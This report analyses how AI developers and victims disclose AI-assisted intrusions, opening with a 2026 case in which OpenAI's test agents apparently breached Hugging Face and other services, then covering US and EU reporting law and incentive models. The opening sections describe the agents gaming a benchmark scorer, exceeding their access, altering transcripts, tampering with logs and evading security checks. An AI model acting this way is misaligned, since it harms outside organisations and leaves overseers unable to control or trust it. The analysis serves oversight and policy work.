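The best-documented intrusion by a developer's own agents is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

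| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents under test reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
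| 19 July | An internal alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also entered accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish detailed reports |

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agent used, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. Readers would probably have assumed that a criminal was responsible.

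OpenAI disclosed its agents' role a day after finding the evidence, which is very fast. Most of the delay came before that, because OpenAI did not realize what its agents had done until a week after the attack peaked. It later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". So the case is better evidence of poor monitoring than of concealment. It is weak evidence that OpenAI would report an intrusion nobody else had noticed, since Hugging Face had already gone public and investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

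OpenAI's first account of the intrusion, published on 21 July, misleadingly said that its security team had discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). It did not mention that the crucial alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. It also said that the agents had broken in to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The outside reviewers later found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. An official report due within 72 hours would probably have recorded the wrong motive.

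The known extent of the damage also grew. On 28 July OpenAI said that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. According to Axios, OpenAI's August report said that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. A statistician could count this as one incident or as at least six intrusions: Hugging Face, the four accounts and OpenAI itself.

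OpenAI let outsiders examine some of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

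But OpenAI influenced what the reviewers could find. Their inquiry went back only to 26 June, so it did not cover what staff had seen in May. It concentrated on 7–13 July, which Greenblatt (2026) describes as the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Without them, outsiders can't judge how much OpenAI's wording encouraged the behavior.

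After the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had carried out most of it. OpenAI also said it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely and is strengthening the isolation of models under test. Closer monitoring should also help OpenAI find more incidents that it could disclose.

### Slower disclosures by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was much slower to report a breach in Australia. In June 2026, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI therefore probably took about two months to detect the breach and chose to wait another month before reporting it.

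OpenAI apologized, saying it had been completing its internal investigation and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The need to check the facts is often a good reason to delay a public announcement, but it is a weaker reason to delay a private warning to the victim. Until the Australian government heard about the breach, it had no reason to examine its logs or look for the weakness.

In July OpenAI had published preliminary findings about Hugging Face within a day, so it evidently could move quickly. But Hugging Face had already found its intruder, while the Australian government had not. The Australian breach was also less serious. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Two cases aren't enough to tell which difference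 mattered more.

Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. That delay covers only public disclosure, so Google may have warned the three companies much earlier. Anthropic took about as long to publish its report on the Chinese campaign, but it did so without a journalist asking and had already notified affected organizations.

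Other developers reported intrusions by their own models after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests, and later published a detailed report. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems before release. These companies may have found the cases only when the news prompted them to search their records, or they may have already known and decided that staying silent had become too risky. Knowing when each company first learned of each intrusion would show which explanation is right.

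Estimates of how many more cases exist vary widely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens more incidents of misbehavior across all major AI companies. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites an account of tens of thousands. Few of the incidents in either count may be intrusions, because an agent can misbehave without breaking into another organization, for example by cheating on a test or looking at a file it should have left alone.

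### What American law requires of developers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California has since joined them, and New York and Illinois will follow.

The United States has no broad federal law requiring AI developers to report intrusions involving their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it if no data breach, harm to investors or consumers, or sector-specific rule is involved. The notification laws described earlier mainly require the victim to report, not the developer whose agent broke in.

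Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor with access to a developer's incident records could find cases the developer had not disclosed. But the Accord is voluntary, and an auditor who reports only to the company does not make those cases public.

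The three state laws require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". The laws use essentially the same definition, which has four categories.

| Category | Actual harm required | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No |
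| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm from an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

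California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Merken and Scarcella put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report. Only California's law could therefore have applied to the intrusions of summer 2026.

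### Testing the Hugging Face breach against the fourth category

Arnold and Llerena assessed the breach against the fourth category in July 2026, before the detailed reports appeared. They concluded that it might meet one or more of the category's conditions, but that it was far less clear whether it met all of them. The later evidence strengthens the case that the breach involved deception but adds little to show that it met the hardest condition.

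One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The outside reviewers then found that agents had altered transcripts of their earlier actions and tried to tamper with logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they put less effort into avoiding humans. OpenAI could argue that the agents were mostly trying to fool a test's scoring program, which isn't obviously one of the developer's "controls". That argument doesn't cover the security checks, so the breach probably meets this condition.

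The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and this condition is probably met too. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. But Arnold and Llerena point out that nothing suggests the test was meant to produce an attack on a real company. It also wasn't designed to find out whether agents would falsify their records.

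Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the most difficult condition, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far less than 50 deaths or a billion dollars. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of misuse or error. However, California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause harm on that scale, and OpenAI itself called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the breach met this condition.

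A developer has to report only if every condition holds, so moderate doubts about each can make the duty unlikely to apply. Suppose a court had an 80% chance of finding deception, an 80% chance of finding that the test was not designed to elicit it, and a 40% chance of finding the increased risk. If these judgments were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that OpenAI had to report (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4).

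If the 15 days began on 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence against its own agents, they ended on 4 August, about three weeks before the reviewers' findings about log tampering came out on 26 August. OpenAI had the transcripts all along, but it would have needed to study them quickly to know whether the law applied.

A report would also have had to contain little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its emergency services office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures gave the public far more information than a filing would have. A statutory report would be more useful in a case like the Medicare breach, where only the developer knew. But that breach seems even less likely to meet the definition, because its effects were minor.

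Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the definition so far. Meanwhile, state officials are using other powers. Dempsey reports that 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. California's attorney general announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September that covered "incidents", in the plural. These demands could uncover intrusions that OpenAI has not disclosed, but the officials may keep their findings confidential during the investigations.

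### Testing it against the European definition

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a duty that sounds broader in the EU since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

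The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the outcomes below (DLA Piper, 2025).

| Outcome | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | No sign of either |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Very unlikely; Hugging Face removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines |
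| Infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Possible if the agents reached personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable; it depends on whether copied code and the cost of recovery count as serious harm to property |

One outcome is enough to make an incident reportable under the EU AI Act, whereas California requires several conditions to be met. Lawyers still disagree about this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article of the Act but say that its definition arguably doesn't cover the breach. They add that the Commission's non-binding guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google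 have signed, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers internal models. The Next Web points out that it applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never meant to release. OpenAI did release the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the AI Office has a stronger case if it relies on that model's part in the attack. If the duty doesn't cover internal models, a developer could run its most capable systems for months without having to report anything they did.

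OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, whether or not it had to. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, after the breach.

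The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the Commission could do so that month or in January, and that it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risks.

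The investigation may end without settling what developers have to report. The AI Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, so the office could fine a company for weak containment without ruling on whether the breach was a serious incident.

### Whether a developer must report a customer's misuse

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to report an ordinary intrusion by a customer. The fourth category in the state laws covers a model that deceives its developer, and a model that helps a hacker at the hacker's request doesn't do that. The other categories apply only to incidents involving injury, death or a catastrophe. A developer would probably have to report an intrusion in which a customer's AI agent shut down a power grid and dozens of people died, but it would not have to report one in which the agent stole designs from 100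 manufacturers.

The European definition could cover more intrusions. It includes incidents that lead to harm "indirectly", which could include a customer's attack using the model. The AI Office has also asked developers how they monitor use. A large theft of personal data might qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights. But a theft of trade secrets would have to count as serious harm to property, and the developer would need to know that the theft had succeeded, which is often impossible for it to tell.

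American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they become aware of it. Congress has created no equivalent duty for hacking, so a developer can legally ban an attacker's account without telling the victim or the police.

The record of misuse depends almost entirely on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's November 2025 report shows that they sometimes publish a great deal. But threat reports are also marketing, so companies have little reason to include attackers they took months to notice.

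### What would show whether developers disclose most of what they know

The most direct test would be an audit of a developer's incident records. For each intrusion, auditors would note when the developer learned of it and when, if ever, it told the victim, an authority and the public. If a developer had hundreds of cases, auditors could estimate the share disclosed to within 10 percentage points from a random sample of about 100. The auditors required under the Accord could do this if the companies gave them complete records and let them publish the result.

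A second test uses intrusions that victims, journalists, police or other researchers discover without the developer's help. Suppose they found 20 intrusions by one company's agents, and the company's internal records showed that it had already known about 15 of them and had told the victims in six. The company would have disclosed 40% of the cases it knew about. The true share might be higher, because outsiders would be less likely to independently discover cases that the developer had reported promptly.

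In cases of misuse, police who seize an attacker's server could ask the developer what it knew about the accounts the attacker used and whether it warned anyone. Anthropic, for example, may hold records of part of the September 2026 campaign, since its models were among those the hacker used. Comparing the date it noticed the activity with the dates of any warnings would show how open it was in a case it had not chosen to publicize.

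Even if a company discloses most of the intrusions it knows about, most intrusions could remain hidden. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 intrusions in a year, and the company notices 30 and discloses 27. It has disclosed 90% of the intrusions it knows about, but only 27% of all those that happened. If a rival also has 100 intrusions, notices 80 and discloses 40, it has disclosed only half of those it knows about, but the public learns of more. Auditors would therefore need to test the company's monitoring as well as its disclosure, for example by having agents stage break-ins to decoy systems and checking how many the company notices.

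## Whether penalties or legal protection bring in more reports

Penalties and legal protection can both make reporting a better choice for victims than staying silent, but nobody has measured how much either raises the share of intrusions that victims report. The best evidence comes from other fields. Danish air traffic controllers reported far more mistakes after a law required reports and protected the people who filed them. Hospital staff, however, report only a small part of the harm patients suffer, often because they don't see it as something to report.

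### A model of the decision to report

Suppose a victim cares only about money. Disclosing an intrusion costs it D in lawsuits, lost customers and other losses. If it hides the intrusion, there is a chance q that the truth comes out anyway, and it then loses D plus a penalty F for hiding it. The victim reports if

D < q(D + F)

so the penalty has to exceed D(1 − q)/q.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of disclosure | Chance that a hidden intrusion comes out | Penalty must exceed |
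|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 5% | $190 million |
| Legal protection halves the cost | $5 million | 5% | $95 million |
| Hidden intrusions come out more often | $10 million | 25% | $30 million |
| Both changes | $5 million | 25% | $15 million |

For comparison, Unisys paid $4 million in the largest of the SEC settlements described earlier.

Penalties have the least effect on small companies, where the most intrusions go unreported, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the fine. If a company worth $2 million has a 1% chance of being discovered, hiding an intrusion costs it at most $20,000 on average. It will report only if disclosure costs less.

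Letting victims report in confidence reduces the penalty needed much more than halving D does. Suppose a confidential report costs $50,000 in staff time and has a 2% chance of leaking. The intrusion may also come out some other way, whether or not the victim reports it. With D at $10 million and q at 5%, reporting adds an expected cost of $240,000, including $190,000 for the risk of a leak. A $4.8 million penalty for failing to report is then enough, compared with $190 million without confidentiality. If the chance of a leak is 10%, the penalty has to be $20 million, so the penalty needed depends heavily on whether victims trust the agency to keep their reports secret.

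Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, derived the same condition from a fuller model, in which a regulator audits companies at random and fines those with unreported breaches. In one of their examples, disclosure costs a fifth as much as the breach, and the fine equals the direct cost of the breach. The regulator then has to audit one company in six to get companies to report. If legal protection halved the cost of disclosure, it would have to audit only one in eleven.

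High penalties would also hit companies that never noticed a breach, since auditors can't tell them from companies that hid one. In the first row of the table, an honest company that missed an intrusion would face a 5% chance of losing $200 million, or an average loss of $10 million, the same as a company that hid the intrusion. A law could spare companies that didn't know, but the regulator would then have to prove what they knew, and companies would have a reason not to look hard for intrusions. Quiet AI-assisted thefts would make this problem worse if victims often missed them.

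Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set sanctions at a level where mandatory reporting benefits society. Mandatory reporting works best when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a second model, in which companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. More detection would improve a count of intrusions, but weaker prevention might also increase the number of intrusions.

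### What the model leaves out

Managers decide whether to report, and their interests differ from the company's. A security chief who fears being prosecuted for a cover-up, as Uber's security chief was, may report an intrusion that the company would rather hide. One who fears losing their job over the intrusion may hide it even if disclosure would be cheaper for the company. Insurance can weaken both fears. *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*, published by the American think tank CSIS, draws on a former government cyber adviser's interviews with more than a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and other specialists. One security chief had used the SEC's disclosure rule to obtain a bigger budget, higher pay and insurance against personal liability.

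The model also leaves out a sense of duty, a reputation for honesty and any help an authority might offer. These seem to matter. Australian companies reported 94 ransom payments in eight months, although the maximum fine for not reporting would have cost them only A$990 on average, assuming a 5% chance of discovery. Either reporting was almost no burden to them, or many of them reported simply because the law required it.

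### What heavier penalties do in practice

*Fool Me Twice?* (2019) studied firms under different notification laws, using data on breaches from 2005 to 2016. Policies that raised the cost of a breach reduced a firm's later breaches by up to 50%. But the data cover only known breaches, so a firm that hid half of its breaches would look the same as one that prevented half.

Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found signs that some firms lie about when they discovered a breach. Insiders' share sales rose sharply in the ten days before the reported discovery date, which suggests that managers already knew. Firms were more likely to misreport the date if the incident was severe or they were under more pressure to meet a deadline, and less likely if they had strong internal controls or faced a high risk of lawsuits.

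So the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to hide an intrusion, but it also seems to make them more honest about the date when they disclose one. The study can't show which effect is larger, because companies that kept their breaches secret aren't in the data. Its result on deadlines points to a risk for laws like CIRCIA, since a company that is running late can claim it recognized a reportable incident later than it did. The intrusion still gets counted, but the false date misleads investigators who want to know how quickly an AI agent worked or how long it went unnoticed.

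Fear of punishment can also lead companies to file unnecessary reports. Security chiefs told CSIS that companies were reporting too many incidents under the SEC's rule because no one wanted to commit to a definition of "material" that might later be used against them. Law firms were also teaching security staff how to write about vulnerabilities to limit liability. A penalty may therefore bring in more filings with less information in each. Some of the lawyers interviewed disagreed, saying that the duty to report counteracts the secrecy their profession is criticized for.

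Ronald Dye showed in 2017 how damages paid to investors can discourage disclosure. If investors who buy shares while a company is hiding bad news can later claim high damages, the shares are safer to buy. This keeps the silent company's share price higher and makes silence more attractive. A fine paid to the government doesn't have this effect, since investors get none of it. The effect may weaken if managers are personally penalized for staying silent.

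AI developers face penalties that are small compared with their revenue. If violations have a 5% chance of being discovered, a developer that stays silent would pay an average of $50,000 under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical paper on companies that sell AI systems, multiplies the scale of enforcement by the chance that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a usable form. In such a model, doubling the fines has the same effect as doubling that chance, and a reporting duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up adds little. If developers that could have stayed silent do report to California, the confidentiality of the filings will probably be a bigger reason than the fine.

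### Protection in aviation

In 1975, the American aviation regulator began offering pilots protection for reporting their mistakes. A year later it handed the reports to NASA, because it expected pilots to be franker with an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA removes names before it adds a report to its database. The waiver of penalties doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot normally has to file within ten days to get it. Even then, the regulator can still find that the pilot broke a rule.

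Reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month in the early years to roughly 100,000 a year recently, but air traffic also grew, and many reports now come through airlines' own safety programs. NASA warns that no one can tell from the numbers how common a problem is. Several thousand reports of planes at the wrong altitude could be most of the cases in a year or a small fraction of them. Pilots also gain the most from reporting mistakes that someone else may have noticed, so the reports probably overrepresent errors that controllers could see.

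In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting mandatory for aviation staff, kept reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment. It also set penalties for staff who failed to report and for officials who broke confidentiality. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the year after. Dangerous events can't have multiplied sixtyfold, so staff must have become far more willing to report, although they may also have started to report more minor events. Because Denmark introduced the duty, the penalty and the protection together, it is impossible to tell from the increase which of them mattered most.

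EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended a similar combination of mandatory reporting and legal protection across the European Union. Pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff must report listed events within 72 hours. Governments generally may not take action over unintentional violations that they learn of only from a report, and employers may not punish staff for mistakes they report. The protection doesn't cover willful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Because the regulation applied in every member state from the same day, a rise in reports afterward wouldn't show how much the regulation had contributed.

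A company that has suffered an intrusion is also harder to reassure than a pilot. A pilot mainly fears losing a license, which one regulator can promise not to take away. No single agency can reassure a company in the same way, because the company fears the reactions of customers, investors and several regulators.

### What hospitals show about missing reports

Medical researchers can read patients' records, find the cases where something went wrong, and check how many of them staff reported. A similar check is rarely possible for intrusions.

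In a 2007 *BMJ* paper, Ali Sari and colleagues did this for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital and found 324 safety incidents.

| How the incident came to light | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Review of records only | 270 |
| Staff report only | 21 |
| Both | 33 |

Staff had reported 54 of the 324 incidents, or 17%. The reviewers missed some incidents too, so the true share is probably lower. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 496 incidents (303 × 54 / 33), of which staff reported 11%. Reporting was worse for harmful incidents, with the reporting system picking up only 6 of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient.

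David Classen and colleagues found an even larger gap in 2011 at three American hospitals. Several detection methods together found 393 cases of harm in 795 patients' records, and voluntary reports caught four of them.

The inspector general of the US health department found in 2012 that hospital staff had reported about 14% of harmful events among Medicare patients. Staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not reported this time. If they had reported those too, the rate would have been only about 39%. Removing the fear of punishment would have had little effect on the events that staff did not consider reportable.

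These studies did not compare hospitals with and without legal protection, so they can't show how much protection helps. But they show that a reporting system can miss most serious cases even when trained staff work next to the victims. Reporting of AI-assisted intrusions could have the same problem, because a victim that mistakes an AI-run theft for an ordinary case of a stolen password will not mention AI, even if it feels safe reporting the theft.

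### Legal protection for companies that report intrusions

The 2015 information-sharing act shields companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information, exempts what they share with the government from public-records laws, and limits regulators' use of it. The act mainly covers technical details, but it also covers the harm an incident caused and a description of stolen data. A victim could therefore share some details of an intrusion under the act, but it would still be liable for the intrusion itself.

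Companies can't be sure how long the protection will last. The act expired on 1 October 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Congress later extended it again, but Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses so far. Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) reports that it was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the dispute is over a free speech provision that Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants in any long-term renewal.

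Researchers could use the lapses to measure how much the protection affects sharing. If companies shared much less during the lapses and sharing recovered afterward, the law would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. An earlier episode suggests that legal protection isn't enough by itself. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that sharing through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the act was fully in force. One reason was that a major contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns.

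*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models companies that decide once whether to share what they know. Every company would gain if all of them shared, but each does better by keeping quiet and learning from the rest, so none shares. Protection from lawsuits reduces the legal risk of sharing but gives a company nothing in return for it. Companies have more reason to share if they deal with each other repeatedly or get useful warnings only when they contribute.

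CISA also runs an older program, based on a 2002 law, that protects confidential information about critical infrastructure. If a company submits information voluntarily and asks for protection, and CISA accepts it, the information is exempt from public-records requests. Regulators and people suing the company also can't use it directly, though they can use the same facts if they get them elsewhere. No published estimate shows how many more intrusions companies report because of this program.

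CIRCIA will combine legal protection for companies that report with a threat to those that don't. According to Ropes & Gray, its protection against regulators covers what a company reports, or gives CISA in answer to a first request, but not what it hands over under a subpoena. CISA can pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who may act on it. A company that stays silent therefore risks losing its protection as well as facing a court order. This should encourage companies to report early, but only if CISA can find out about intrusions they didn't report.

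Australia has a similar arrangement for ransom payments. The government generally can't use a company's report to take action against the company, except over a crime or a breach of the reporting duty. Similar limits apply to information that companies voluntarily give the national cyber security coordinator. Regulators may still use their own powers to demand the same facts. The duty to report ransom payments and the protection for those reports began together, so the effect of the protection can't be determined from the 94 reports.

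Australia's new Cyber Incident Review Board extends the no-blame approach from reports to investigations. Egan and Nie note that it conducts no-fault reviews and was inspired by the American board that President Trump disbanded. But they also praise the American board for exposing Microsoft's "avoidable errors", after which Microsoft promised to adopt all of the board's recommendations. Naming a company's mistakes can get it to promise changes, but it also gives the next company a reason to cooperate less. No study has measured how no-fault reviews affect the number of intrusions that companies report.

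All these promises depend on the agency's own security. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that reports can leak data and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. In early 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything, but a company deciding whether to describe its weaknesses to the agency could reasonably think a leak more likely after the breach.

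### Whether protection lets negligent companies off

The main objection to legal protection, raised by P'ng, is that it could excuse negligent security. People whose data was stolen would lose their claim to compensation, and companies would have less reason to invest in security. The usual reply is that the law can protect the report without excusing the negligence. If a company failed to install an update for two years, its report couldn't be used as evidence, but its maintenance records still could.

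That answers the objection in principle, but such narrow protection may do little to encourage public disclosure. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million by disclosing an intrusion, and only $1 million of that comes from the use of the report as evidence, while the rest comes from the negligence itself and from lost customers. Protecting the report lowers D to $9 million, and the penalty needed at a 5% chance of discovery falls only from $190 million to $171 million.

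A confidential report avoids most of these losses, but partly because the people harmed may never learn that they have a claim. Separate laws on notifying those people therefore have to stay in force, and a company that must notify thousands of customers gains less from confidentiality. Offering confidentiality in exchange for reports works best for intrusions that exposed no personal data, such as thefts of designs. American law often doesn't require companies to report those, so a duty to report them confidentially could bring in many more reports without taking away anyone's right to hear about a breach.

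Another option is to protect only companies that took reasonable care. CWAG (2021), an association of state attorneys general, explored a "safe harbor" for companies that follow accepted security standards. Its working group agreed that enforcement alone was unlikely to bring real change. A safe harbor rewards good security, but careless companies would have as much reason to hide intrusions as before, which would distort the statistics. Suppose 100 companies suffer intrusions, half of them careful and half careless, and 20% of each group report. If the safe harbor raises the careful companies' reporting rate to 60%, total reports double from 20 to 40, and 30 of the 40 come from careful companies. Someone who saw only the reports might conclude that following the standards made an intrusion more likely.

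*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, warns against giving companies blanket immunity if they are certified as meeting a standard. It predicts that companies will suppress findings about AI incidents to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as some already do after intrusions. It recommends clearer liability rules and an easy way to report anonymously to a government database, with trend analysis and advice provided in return. Anonymity would remove much of the fear of reporting. But an agency that doesn't know who sent a report can't ask later whether investigators found signs of AI, or easily tell whether two reports describe the same intrusion.

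## What a reporting system needs to produce reliable counts

A count of AI-assisted intrusions is reliable if researchers can use it to estimate how many happened. They need to know the reporting rate and the recognition rate. The definitions also have to stay the same from year to year, and the authorities have to publish the results in a form that outsiders can analyze. No existing source meets all four conditions. Meeting them doesn't require every victim to report. For tracking AI risk, a system that captures a known 20% of intrusions is better than one that captures an unknown share between 30% and 90%.

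### How a new law can look like a wave of attacks

Suppose 300 AI-assisted intrusions occur in a year (all figures here are illustrative). Victims report 20% of them, or 60, and recognize AI's part in 40% of those, so the count is 24. The next year, there are again 300, but a new law doubles the reporting rate. Victims now report 120 and recognize AI's part in 48, so the count doubles even though attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

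Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare an informal count with a mandatory one. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's records with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from news reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.2. The comparison is slightly unfair because the database isn't limited to California and tends to miss minor collisions. Still, the news-based count gave almost no indication of when collisions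 rose and fell.

Incident counts also need to be compared with mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while the number per million miles seemed to fall, though this could be due to chance. Intrusion counts need a denominator too. For outside attackers, it could be the number of organizations of each size, and for AI developers' own agents, the hours the agents worked. Without it, a developer that doubled its use of agents and halved their rate of intrusions would seem to have made no progress.

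### Measuring what the count leaves out

An agency could measure the reporting rate by auditing organizations at random. Inspectors would search each organization's logs for intrusions and check which ones it had reported. The US tax authority similarly audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. To measure how often organizations recognize that an intrusion involved AI, experienced investigators would re-examine a random sample of the reports that don't mention it.

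The table continues the example, assuming that the 300 AI-assisted intrusions are among 3,000 intrusions of all kinds and, for simplicity, that victims never wrongly blame AI. In practice, the agency would also have to correct for such false alarms, as described earlier.

| Step (illustrative figures) | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of all intrusions | 600 | 1,200 |
| Reports that mention AI | 24 | 48 |
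| Intrusions that inspectors find in their audits | 200 | 200 |
| Audited intrusions that victims had reported | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| Other reports that investigators re-examine (one in three) | 192 | 384 |
| AI-assisted cases they find | 12 | 24 |
| Estimated AI-assisted cases among all reports | 24 + 3 × 12 = 60 | 48 + 3 × 24 = 120 |
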